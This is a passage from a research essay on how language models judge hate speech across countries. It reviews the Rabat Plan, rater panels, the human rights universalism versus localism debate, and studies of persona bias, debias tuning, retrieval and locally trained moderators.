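| Speaker | Standing with the audience | Religious authority for many readers | Little authority for most readers |
| Intent | Whether the speaker means to incite; carelessness is not enough | The same | The same |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | The same | The same |
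| Extent | Reach, and whether the audience has the means to act | Many followers live near Muslim shops | Few followers do |
| Likelihood | A reasonable chance of action against the group | High | Low |

*The six factors of the Rabat Plan, applied to an invented post.*

A moderator could reasonably remove the post in Sri Lanka and leave it up in Chile. Four of the factors change with the place, so a model may be correct to give different verdicts for the two countries. Intent and content stay the same, so reading the identical words as more malicious because they came from Sri Lanka would need another justification.

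The name "Sri Lanka" supplies very little of the information in the table. It doesn't give the date, the monk's following or the state of local tensions, though the plan calls for considering the situation "prevalent at the time the speech was made". A model that treated every such post from Sri Lanka as if it were written in early 2018 would be relying on a fixed picture of the country. The six factors also show why persona prompts test the wrong thing. Telling a moderator that it is Sri Lankan doesn't change the danger to Muslim shopkeepers, whereas a cue about the speaker at least concerns the place where harm might follow.

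The plan does not list majority approval among its factors, so it does not support clearing a sexist post for Saudi Arabia because a model assumes most Saudis wouldn't mind it. A receptive audience makes action against the target more likely, which counts towards removal.

A local law is not an automatic reason to flag a post either. OHCHR argues that restrictions should protect people, not belief systems, and the plan calls on states to repeal their blasphemy laws. A model that flags a joke about clerics because local law forbids it may be correct about the law, but it applies the law in a way the plan rejects. A platform may still decide that it has to obey the law, but that decision is separate from calling the joke hateful.

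The plan is of limited use as a guide to moderation. Its threshold is for criminal offences, so it is much higher than the threshold in most platform policies, and the remark about girls' singing would not come near it in any country. The plan also covers national, racial and religious hatred but not hatred of women, so its factors apply to sexist posts only by analogy. They are useful for choosing which facts to give a model, but not for deciding how strict the model should be.

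Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that a text is never toxic in itself. Toxicity arises when a particular audience, in a particular setting, perceives a broken norm and feels stress because of it. A vicious message in Chinese would score low if the recipient couldn't read Chinese. On this view, h(x,c) has no meaning until the researcher specifies the audience and whose norms apply. Specifying both would be useful for anyone recruiting "Saudi raters".

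The two approaches can give opposite answers. A post that delights bigots causes them no stress, but under the Rabat factors an eager audience is a sign of danger. Asking only whether a post is "hateful" mixes the two. It would be better to ask the people a post attacks how it affects them, and to ask people who know the local tensions how likely the post is to lead to harm.

### Whose judgement counts as the country's?

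The test treats h(x,c) as a known quantity. In the countries that matter most here, it is the hardest part to measure.

Raters may be afraid to answer honestly. OHCHR describes governments that persecute members of minorities under vague incitement laws, "with a chilling effect on others". OHCHR's report isn't about people who label posts for researchers, and none of the rater studies described earlier measured the effect of fear. But a rater in Riyadh could easily worry about being on record as calling a joke about clerics harmless. If enough raters flag such jokes to be safe, h(x,c) will be too high, and a model that censors religious criticism will appear to match local opinion. Fear might matter less for sexist posts, or it might push women to clear posts they find hateful.

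Survey researchers have a technique for this called randomised response. Each rater privately tosses a coin for every post. If it lands heads, the rater answers "not hateful" regardless; if it lands tails, the rater answers honestly. Nobody can then hold a "not hateful" answer against anyone. Half of the honest flags survive on average, so

true flag rate = 2 × observed flag rate

and an observed 38% means a true rate of 76%. At that rate, the researcher needs about five times as many ratings for the same precision. The method also works only if raters trust it. It protects people who are afraid to clear a post, so for posts that people are afraid to flag, the forced answer has to be "hateful".

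Exiles can speak more freely than residents, but they are not a random sample of the population. Many left because they disagreed with the government or with prevailing customs, and after ten years abroad, their sense of local slang may be out of date. In the invented example, suppose Saudi exiles flag 86% of the sexist posts while residents flag 76%. If the exiles are used as the standard, Saudis appear 6 points stricter than the mixed panel instead of 4 points more lenient, and the unexplained part of the model's fall grows from 3 points to 13.

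Neither figure is clearly right, so it is more honest to report both as a range. If the two panels disagree only on posts that are risky to discuss, such as those about clerics or the royal family, fear is a likely cause. The exiles probably have different standards if the panels disagree just as much on insults to a football team's supporters.

A panel's average can hide divisions among its raters, even when they are free to answer honestly. For example, a Saudi panel with equal numbers of women and men could reach 76% because the women flag 88% of the sexist posts and the men flag 64%. The model's 68% with the Saudi cue would then be 4 points from the men's rate but 20 points from the rate of the women, whom the posts insult. In-country raters also tend to be citizens, and Saudi Arabia has millions of foreign workers who may be the targets of posts about migrants. Researchers should report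 h(x,c) separately for the group under attack wherever the panel is large enough.

A government's position is often much easier to find than its population's views, but it is a poor substitute for them. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that were censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the tweets by type. The largest group was harmful content, such as racism and obscenity, in Germany and France, and political speech in India and Turkey. One tweet censored in India accused the country of using cluster bombs against civilians.

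Small models that Yadav and colleagues trained on these tweets reproduced the Turkish decisions very well, scoring about 92 out of 100. The models learned which posts were blocked, but this doesn't show that they understand the Turkish context, since Turkish people may have objected to many of those decisions. Even without special training, a model can mistake a government's censorship for its people's views, as Anthropic's 2023 model did with Russia.

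Researchers can test whether a model's flags reflect state censorship or local opinion by adding a third quantity, g(x,c), which is 1 if the authorities block text x in country c and 0 if they don't. The informative posts are those that the authorities block but local people consider harmless, and those that local people find hateful but the authorities tolerate. If naming Turkey raises the probability of a flag mainly for the first kind, the model's flags reflect state censorship rather than local opinion. The censored tweets could supply g(x,c) for Turkey, but Turkish raters would still need to judge them.

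Country indices are not a fully objective measure of context either. Piot and colleagues took their countries from rankings published by Our World in Data, but someone has to decide which rights go into such an index and how much weight each one gets. If a model becomes more lenient about sexism the lower a country ranks on women's rights, it may be responding to real conditions or repeating the country's reputation. We can't tell which from its agreement with the index, because it may have learned from the same reports and news stories that shape both the rankings and the clichés. An index of laws is also a poor guide to opinions. Women in a country with bad laws may be stricter about sexist posts because of those laws.

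Single, checkable facts are more useful than an overall rank. For example, Saudi Arabia has allowed women to drive since June 2018. A researcher could give a model the same post about women drivers, with a cue that the speaker is Saudi and a date in either 2016 or 2020. A model that uses facts about the country has a reason to treat the two versions differently, because in 2016 the post could support a ban that was in force. A model that relies on a general image of Saudi Arabia would probably give the same verdict both times.

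### What published studies have done

| Study | What the models did | Fictional or arbitrary cue | Raters from the group named | Post-by-post comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piot and colleagues | Judged hate speech as people from various countries | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Judged whether posts were hateful in five countries | Partly: names of other real countries | Yes | Partly |
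| Occhipinti and colleagues | Rated texts as members of demographic groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bladon and Bent | Took sides in disputes between countries | Yes | No | No |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Wrote political texts set in different places | Yes | No | No |

*All five studies changed the country or group while keeping the rest of the task the same, at least in their main comparisons.*

Some studies use invented places and others have suitable local raters, but none has both. Lee and colleagues come nearest to a full test of moderation. They also asked about the wrong countries, which provides a rough check on the effect of naming any country. "Partly" in the last column means that they scored agreement on each post, but didn't report whether the posts where the model's answer changed were the ones on which the countries' raters disagree. Occhipinti and colleagues have the best method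 for handling the human ratings, but their groups are defined by race, gender, age and education, and all their texts are in English.

A researcher could now run the whole test for Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States without recruiting anyone. The 1,580 posts already have labels from all five countries, so the researcher would need only a current model, a few invented names and a list of the posts whose verdicts changed. Nigeria would be harder because its sample contains only 51 hateful tweets, and a single changed verdict among them shifts the result by 2 percentage points. For Afghanistan, China and Saudi Arabia, the first two steps are just as easy, but the last two have to wait for panels of raters who can answer safely.

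## Is agreement with Western views always a bias?

Agreement with Western views is not always a bias. A model that says a man is never justified in beating his wife agrees with most people in the West, and that is no reason to retrain it. Agreement becomes a bias when Western opinion is the only basis for a verdict. People disagree about what the basis should be. Some would apply universal human rights to every post, some would leave the standard to local communities, and some would decide question by question. None of them has a good reason to change the verdict on the song remark just because the prompt places it in Saudi Arabia, but they disagree about which of Llama 3.1's two answers was better.

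### One standard for every country

Universalists want a moderator to apply the same human rights wherever a post comes from. A woman in Riyadh has the same claim as a woman in Boston to speak freely and to be safe from hatred, so a moderator that protects her less because of where she lives discriminates against her. Users can also read a human rights treaty and hold a platform to it, which they can't do with the intuitions of its policy staff.

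The main treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which binds the states that join it. Its Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without exception and the right to express them with some limits. In *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, interprets freedom of expression as covering even "deeply offensive" expression.

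A government may restrict speech only through a public law that is precise enough for people to know in advance what they may say. Religious or customary law does not count. The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it works, that no milder measure would, and that the government can show a direct and immediate connection between the words and a specific threat.

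Two Canadian cases show how the Committee applies the necessity condition. A ban on advertising in one language to protect speakers of another does not meet the condition if the government could protect them without restricting speech. But Canada met the condition when it moved a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community into a non-teaching post, because this protected children of that faith at school.

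The Committee requires that limits protecting "public morals" not rest only on a single tradition, so the exception can't be used to enforce just any local custom. This excludes a ban based only on Saudi religious doctrine and, by the same reasoning, one based only on American ideas of good manners. The Committee also refuses governments a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives them to judge local needs.

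A model that applied this standard would sometimes disagree with Western governments. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, as quoted by IRIS, a European media law newsletter. The United States joined the treaty in 1992 with a reservation that protects its free speech law from that article. The Committee also rejects laws that punish opinions about historical facts, and several European countries have such laws against Holocaust denial. It is just as critical of laws against insulting a head of state, such as Thailand's.

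Article 19 would probably protect the song remark in any country. Article 20 doesn't mention sex, although the definition of hate speech that Piot and colleagues use includes gender. A government could argue that it was protecting women, since Article 3 guarantees women and men equal enjoyment of Covenant rights (text published by Taiwan's Office of the President). But it would have to show the specific threat posed by one person's dislike of songs by girls. A strict universalist would therefore leave the post up for Saudis and Americans alike. By that standard, if a flag meant removal, Llama 3.1 would have reached the better outcome when it was playing a Saudi.

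However, the question in the prompt was whether the remark was hateful, and a hateful remark can still deserve protection. The Covenant also binds governments rather than companies. Hiding a post is much milder than jailing its author, so a universalist could let platforms use a lower threshold as long as it was the same for everyone. The verdict could still vary with the facts, as it did between Sri Lanka and Chile for the monk's call to boycott Muslim shops, but an instruction to adopt a Saudi identity adds no facts about the post.

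### Are human rights themselves Western?

Critics of universalism say it passes off Western values as everyone's. The Covenant builds on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. At the time, European powers still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia, and only four African states were UN members. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association had warned against a declaration based only on the values of Western Europe and America. If an American company now uses a model to enforce those values, it holds the grandchildren of colonial subjects to rules their families had no part in writing.

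The drafting history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights weakens this objection. Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the leading drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India persuaded the others to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in the first article. Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration, including Afghanistan and China, and none voted against. Eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), a study of language models and human rights, mentions support from 58 nations, but that was the UN's entire membership at the time.

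No state voted against the Covenant in 1966, when the UN's members included dozens of former colonies. Taiwan, which can't join UN treaties, wrote the Covenant's provisions into domestic law in 2009. African, Arab and South-East Asian states have adopted their own human rights charters. Zhou and colleagues say these charters share the same core principles but give more weight to collective rights, state sovereignty or local values.

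A government's vote for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is weak evidence of what its people believe. Two of the Declaration's main non-Western drafters, P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, had doctorates from American universities. China signed the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined it.

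Dissidents give a better answer to the claim that their cultures don't want these rights. Liu Xiaobo helped write Charter 08, a manifesto that called human rights universal and asked China's government to respect them, and a court sentenced him to eleven years in prison. Loujain al-Hathloul campaigned against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, and the authorities arrested her weeks before they lifted the ban. Women who marched against Taliban rule in Kabul in 2022 chanted "bread, work, freedom".

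Dissidents, like exiles, are not a random sample of their countries, so we can't infer from them what most Saudis think. But rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority or the government dislikes. A moderator that removed al-Hathloul's posts out of respect for Saudi culture would be siding with the officials who jailed her. International standards may also be the only ones such people can appeal to. In *Article 19*, Coliver expected the Committee's interpretation to matter especially in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional bodies to rule on human rights complaints.

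### Letting local people decide

Localists argue that if the harm of speech depends on what the words mean to local readers, the people who understand that meaning are the best judges of the harm. Tonneau and colleagues note that perceptions of hate can vary greatly across cultures, and no treaty lists the insults that hurt people in Singapore or Lagos.

Localists also object to who makes the decisions. Even if everyone accepts Article 19, somebody has to decide whether removing a post is necessary, and for much of the world that has been a foreign company. Users in Kabul, for example, can't vote out its policy staff. Good rules did little for Sri Lankans in 2018, when Facebook had almost nobody who could read Sinhala. Localists see close agreement with American raters as a warning sign, even when the verdict is defensible, because it suggests that the system relies on American judgement.

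It is hard to say who counts as the local community. In the World Values Survey answers that Zhou and colleagues cite, only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand. A moderator that followed majority opinion in Tajikistan might clear posts that excuse such violence. Localists can reply that the people a post attacks should decide, in this case Tajik women. That would be a better standard, but it depends on the general principle that the targets of abuse should have a say, which a local majority may also reject.

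A localist would first ask where the post with the song remark came from and who read it. It probably didn't come from Saudi Arabia, in which case Saudi opinion has no bearing on it, and telling the model that the post was Saudi could only mislead the model. If a Saudi had written the remark for Saudi readers, their views would count, especially those of Saudi women who sing. None of the rater studies included them.

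### Do less Western models conflict with human rights more often?

If Western opinion and human rights usually coincide, making models less Western could have a cost. Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages. The models answered World Values Survey questions, and the researchers ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched each model's. They then compared that ranking with one for each letter of WEIRD, using average years of schooling for "educated", for example. Ignoring ties, the measure is

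τ = (pairs of countries in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The researchers used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, three of the five models under test, to check every answer for conflicts with human rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of these three models flagged it as breaking an article of a human rights document.

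| Model | Match with Western countries (τ) | Universal Declaration | Arab charter | African charter | South-East Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 12.3% | 15.2% | 14.2% |

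*Share of answers that the judges found in conflict with each document, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce output that violates human rights. That difference is in percentage points and holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, did about as badly as Qwen.

The pattern also depends on the document. Under the Universal Declaration, the more Western model has the lower violation rate in eight of the ten possible pairs of the five models. The number is five under the Arab and African charters and four under the South-East Asian declaration, about what chance would produce.

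Using models as judges adds further doubt. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert to settle disagreements, and the judges' verdicts matched the final labels 91% of the time. But if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would still be right 86% of the time. GPT-4 also did best in a test it helped to judge. A judge's preference for its own answers can't fully explain this, because BLOOM was also a judge and did worst under the Universal Declaration.

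Some of the "violations" are factual claims rather than opinions. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a breach of the right to take part in government, although saying that an abuse happens does not imply approving of it. Other answers were plainly sexist, but they came from both ends of the scale. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time.

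The survey answers show why closeness to Western opinion is a poor measure of bias. A model's score rises both when it condemns wife-beating, as most New Zealanders do, and when it expresses "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, as most Germans do. The condemnation can be defended to anyone on grounds of women's rights, but the confidence in the police, which only 31% of Libyans shared, reflects German experience.

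### Which rights do models give up most readily?

Rights also compete with one another and with aims such as public safety. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right for a stated reason. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, two levels of severity and three settings (normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster). In one, people in hurricane shelters must wear electronic wristbands that track their movements.

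The researchers used Google Translate to produce versions in seven other languages, including Chinese and Hindi. Eleven models wrote a paragraph on whether each action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Most models accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A universalist would call this a fault, because the government's action is the same in every language. A localist would want to know what Chinese and Hindi speakers think, but the study compares the models with only four people, all computer science students who rated 20 scenarios in English. Even their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

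Translation errors may explain some of the difference. The published Chinese version of the hurricane scenario translates "power" in "without power" as authority rather than electricity. But the Romanian version has a similar mistake, and Romanian scores were only slightly above the English ones.

The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and rest, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as free expression and a fair trial. Samway and colleagues found this in every model they tested, including the Chinese ones.

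This order could be a Western preference. UN members disagreed so strongly about which of the two groups of rights mattered more that they split the planned treaty into two covenants, according to the St Helena Equality and Human Rights Commission's page on the treaty. The United States ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. A model that ranks free assembly above schooling seems closer to the American position.

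The results for individual rights fit that explanation badly. Samway and colleagues count property as a civil right, and few rights are more closely associated with American politics, yet the models accepted limits on property more readily than on most other rights. They also readily accepted limits on freedom of movement. They were least likely to accept limits on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law. The Covenant forbids governments to suspend the ban on torture or the right to legal recognition even in an emergency, while neither covenant contains a right to property. So the models may have learned distinctions that international law already makes.

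The scenarios could also produce this order. In one scenario, a government limits the right to rest by cancelling leave and imposing overtime during civil unrest. In another, security forces violate freedom from arbitrary arrest by holding people without charge in secret locations. Both have the highest severity rating, but people of almost any political tradition would probably object more to the secret detention. Every scenario also involves government action, whereas people often lose economic rights because a government does nothing.

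We also can't infer much from the order about how stable a model's preferences are. When Gemma 3 was told to defend government authority, its average score rose from 2.27, one of the lowest, to almost 5. Until people in several countries rate the same scenarios, the preference for civil and political rights is weak evidence of a Western slant.

### Sorting the questions first

Many people think torture should be judged by universal standards and manners by local ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this mixed view into a procedure in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. Their benchmark, X-Value, contains 4,750 answers to questions about public issues in 14 languages. Native speakers first decide whether an issue is global or regional, and whether there is consensus on it or legitimate disagreement, which the researchers call pluralism.

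An answer on a consensus issue has to support the accepted position firmly. An answer on a disputed issue should cover at least two mainstream views and respect local sensitivities. Both must avoid faults such as invented facts and insults.

This approach avoids the worst results of the other two. A model doesn't have to offer arguments for child abuse out of respect for a local custom, and it doesn't have to impose one country's view of a military intervention on everyone else. Whether Westerners agree with an answer makes no difference in itself.

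Chen and colleagues tested ten recent models as judges of these answers. When given the detailed criteria, the models matched the human verdicts on 74% to 83% of answers. All ten did worse on gender and human rights than they did on average.

Some of the models' mistakes came from too much deference to supposed local views. One Urdu question asked whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. Human annotators passed an answer that rejected the idea, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed it for leaving out conservative religious arguments. The model treated women's right to work as more open to debate in Pakistan than native Urdu speakers did. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake about reproductive rights in Spain, so the deference can't come only from assumptions about Muslim countries. The prompt may have encouraged this deference by telling each model that it was an expert from the country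 and should consider the country's culture.

The procedure's verdict depends on who sorts the issues and how, and the song remark is hard to sort. Chen and colleagues' guidelines list "protection of basic human rights" as a global consensus but "evolution of views on gender roles" as a matter of global disagreement. Under these guidelines, a moderator should condemn the remark everywhere if it denies girls equal respect, but treat it as one opinion among several if it expresses a view about what girls should do. The guidelines can't settle which description is right.

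The guidelines also treat local laws in force as a regional consensus. If a law requires a wife to obey her husband, a model following the guidelines could approve an answer that defends that law. The UN Human Rights Committee would first ask whether the law is compatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers while playing natives of nine countries and of the Arab world, to show how much countries disagree. The Arab persona agreed with the German and French ones on fewer than 70% of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign of conflicting values, but no Arabs, Germans or French people took part, so the figures may only reflect how the model portrays Arabs. If designers used such figures to decide which questions are open to disagreement, their standard would include any stereotypes in that portrayal.

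Treaties that a country has joined, and surveys that report women's and minorities' answers separately, would be a sounder starting point. Afghanistan joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1983, so women's equal rights would count as settled there, whatever the Taliban decree. A localist could object that a Soviet-backed government joined it.

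## What reduces the distortion, and what does it cost?

Retraining halved the amount of hate speech that Llama 3.1 missed when given an Afghan persona, and moderation models trained on local text have outperformed general ones in Singapore and Taiwan. But a model that learns to ignore the country may also ignore relevant facts about it. Local knowledge avoids that problem, but people have to supply it, and none of the studies below collected any from Afghanistan, China or Saudi Arabia.

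### Training a model to ignore the country

Piot and colleagues call their method debias tuning. They retrained Llama 3.1, Nemo and Phi-4-mini on 19,306 labelled posts, using only the Afghan, Bruneian, Qatari and Saudi personas, which let them test whether any improvement extended to the other eight countries. They trained one version of each model on English posts and another on posts in the personas' languages.

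Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For a post x with the label y, the loss here is

average = ½ [L(x, y) + L(x_c, y)]
total = average × (1 + α)

where x_c is the same post with a country persona, and L is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The penalty α is above zero if the model is right without the persona and wrong with it, or if either answer is invalid. Otherwise it is zero.

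Take the remark about girls' singing, which the dataset labels as hateful, and suppose that α is 0.5 when it applies.

| Case | "Hateful", no persona | "Hateful", Saudi persona | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona spoils a correct verdict | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Persona corrects a wrong verdict | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Right both times | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

*Invented probabilities.*

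The first two cases have the same average, but the penalty applies only when the persona makes the model's prediction worse. Even without the penalty, this loss would train the model to reproduce the dataset's labels under a persona. Piot and colleagues report no run with α set to zero, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed beyond ordinary retraining.

| Persona | Used in retraining | Before | After |
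|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Yes | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| Brunei | Yes | 78.6% | 31.9% |
| North Korea | No | 91.7% | 35.7% |
| Nigeria | No | 62.1% | about 25% |
| Uganda | No | 62.0% | about 25% |
| Cuba | No | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| Nicaragua | No | 76.5% | 65.9% |
| Russia | No | 78.9% | 68.3% |

*Llama 3.1's miss rates on English posts before and after the English version of the retraining, from Piot and colleagues.*

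The miss rate with the Saudi persona fell from 78% to 39% in the version trained on the personas' languages. In the English version, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 77.9% with a persona and from 79.2% to 80.0% without one.

Piot and colleagues also say that the method made performance more equitable across countries, but their figures give little support for that. Among the personas in the table, miss rates ranged from 62% to 92% before retraining and from about 25% to 68% afterwards, so the gap between the best and worst grew. The researchers report that Afghanistan, Brunei and Saudi Arabia no longer differed significantly from the United Kingdom. But all three p-values are just under 0.01, so the differences are still significant by the threshold the researchers had set. The British figure is also based on only about fifty hateful posts.

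The other two models gained much less. Phi-4-mini hardly changed. Nemo's accuracy rose by 1.2 points without a persona and 0.3 points with one, so the gap the method was meant to close widened slightly.

Some of Llama 3.1's improvement came from flagging more posts of every kind. The published scores imply that the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from about 9% to 14% with a persona, and from about 16% to almost 20% without one. The researchers read a sample of the harmless posts that the retrained models flagged. About half contained friendly swearing or negative words used innocently. Another 14% quoted or mentioned someone else's prejudice, as in a sarcastic post about the claim that "girls suck at basketball".

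### The same training can remove useful context

The loss uses one label y for every country. Suppose British raters have labelled a post containing "Paki" as hateful, and the model flags it when the prompt names no country. If a Pakistani cue then leads the model to clear the post, because the word is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan, the loss counts this as an error and adds the penalty. This would train the model to apply the British meaning in Pakistan.

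Piot and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their preprint but did not measure it. They could have tested the retrained models on the posts that Lee and colleagues collected, since raters from the five countries disagreed on 44% of them. If the retrained Llama 3.1 matched each country's ratings less closely than before, that loss would be a drawback of the method.

Research on other kinds of group difference suggests that the cost is real. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, gave ten models from 2024 a set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half called for treating two groups differently. For example, a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates when it hires an executive director. The other half called for treating the groups alike. The researchers used two measures:

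difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction
contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose 100 questions call for a distinction and 100 don't. A model that draws 60 correct distinctions and 20 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 for the share of real differences it identifies. It scores 0.75 for the share of its distinctions that are correct. If a new prompt makes it draw 80 correct distinctions and 60 unwarranted ones, the first score rises to 0.80 but the second falls to 0.57.

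Wang and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested prompts. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every test, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness, but also made the models draw more distinctions where none belonged. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can make a model draw distinctions only where they matter. Four of their eight sets of questions are specifically about the United States, and the models are old, but a moderation prompt such as "ignore the country" or "consider the country" has the same problem.

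If the country is irrelevant, a platform that writes its own prompts can leave it out with no downside. Retraining makes more sense for a chatbot whose memory already contains the user's country.

### Looking up what a community finds hurtful

Another approach, retrieval, leaves the model unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the post and adds them to the prompt. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) worked with two minorities in Bangladesh, the Hindus and the Chakma, to build such a collection. The Chakma are an Indigenous people who live mostly in the Chittagong Hill Tracts.

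Eleven Hindus and eleven Chakma spent a month in private online groups, sharing posts that they found insensitive and that the majority often saw as harmless. They explained why each post hurt, drawing on scripture, rights documents and their own experience. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. GPT-4 then gave feedback on posts, with and without these examples, in five roles including teacher, mediator and judge.

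One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't realise how little they knew. Without retrieval, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in it. With retrieval, it called the post potentially "dismissive or condescending" and suggested more respectful wording. A Chakma expert thought the answer with retrieval was more accurate. But in another post, both versions missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women, although GPT-4 did object to the term used for their people.

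The evaluation can't show whether retrieval makes moderation judgements more accurate. Das and colleagues showed that retrieval changed GPT-4's wording significantly, and asked two experts to review the answers to ten posts. Fifteen other people chose the most useful feedback, and their preferred role varied with their ethnicity but not with their religion. The test posts came from the same collection that the model could search, so it may have found the explanation for the post it was judging. None of the test posts were harmless, so a system that objected to every mention of idols or the army would have done well.

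That gap matters because the post about the army is also a political opinion. Advice to rephrase it is mild, but a platform that removed such posts would restrict debate about a military presence. "Insensitive" is a much lower threshold than "hateful", and a collection of grievances contains no examples of what people should be free to say. But the collection has a practical advantage over retraining, because the community can read, correct and add to it.

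### Background notes and human moderators

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *LLM-C3MOD*. They wanted to help people moderate posts from unfamiliar cultures, since platforms often lack native speakers. In an early trial, two students from Indonesia and Germany read translated Korean comments. Both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, but Koreans widely condemn those who served the Japanese colonial government and don't find the phrase offensive.

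The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out phrases that need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note without judging the post.
2. Three copies of GPT-4o read the note and judge the post. If they all agree, their verdict is final.
3. If one disagrees, three people from outside Korea read the same note and decide by majority.

The researchers tried this method on 171 Korean comments, chosen because each required cultural understanding. The method matched the Korean labels on 78% of them, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. People had to judge only 28 comments, which reduced their work by 83.6%.

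Most of the gain came from the second step. The three copies agreed on 143 comments and were right about 112 of them, roughly nine more than GPT-4o alone would have been. Human moderators were right about 21 of the other 28. Park and colleagues compare this 75% with 43% for GPT-4o, but 43% is the score of the weakest of the three copies. One copy disagreed with the other two each time, so their individual scores imply that a majority vote would have been right 17 times, about four fewer than the human moderators.

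A separate test suggests that the notes themselves help, although it used only 12 comments. With notes, accuracy rose from 22% to 61% for three people from outside Korea and from 67% to 92% for GPT-4o. The people judged the same comments twice, so some of their improvement may come from practice.

In the main test, accuracy rose for comments that depended on Korean sentiment or internet culture, but fell from 78% to 75% for those that depended on factual knowledge. The system also cannot catch a unanimous mistake. It made 31 such mistakes. The original Korean raters had all agreed with one another on 14 of them, so a native speaker would probably have noticed those 14.

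South Korea has a large, free web to search. Where the state controls much of what people publish, the "factual" note could repeat the government's position, as models trained on Chinese state news did. For Afghanistan, a search might mostly return foreign reporting, which is the source of the stereotype according to the narrative explanation.

### Training on local posts and local judgements

Background notes don't tell a model how bad a post must be before local people call it hateful. Labels do. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, built a small moderation model for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They scored it with F1, which balances wrongful flags against misses:

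F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the model flags. The average F1 was 80.3% with Singaporean comments as training data and 45.3% with public English datasets. Adding the public datasets to the Singaporean comments raised it only to 81.5%.

The final training set had only 26,207 texts, and the model takes under two minutes to retrain. It remains weak in Tamil, and adding machine-translated Tamil made it worse. The Singapore government's technology agency built the model and chose the categories of harm for its own needs, so the model's "local" standard is partly the government's.

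Tan and colleagues saved money by having three language models label the training data. They compared six models and kept the three whose labels agreed best with those of six human annotators. This check is essential because model raters could otherwise pass their own slant on to the new moderator. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models as raters of Bangla hate speech and found widespread bias, confused labels and strong sensitivity to small changes in the instructions.

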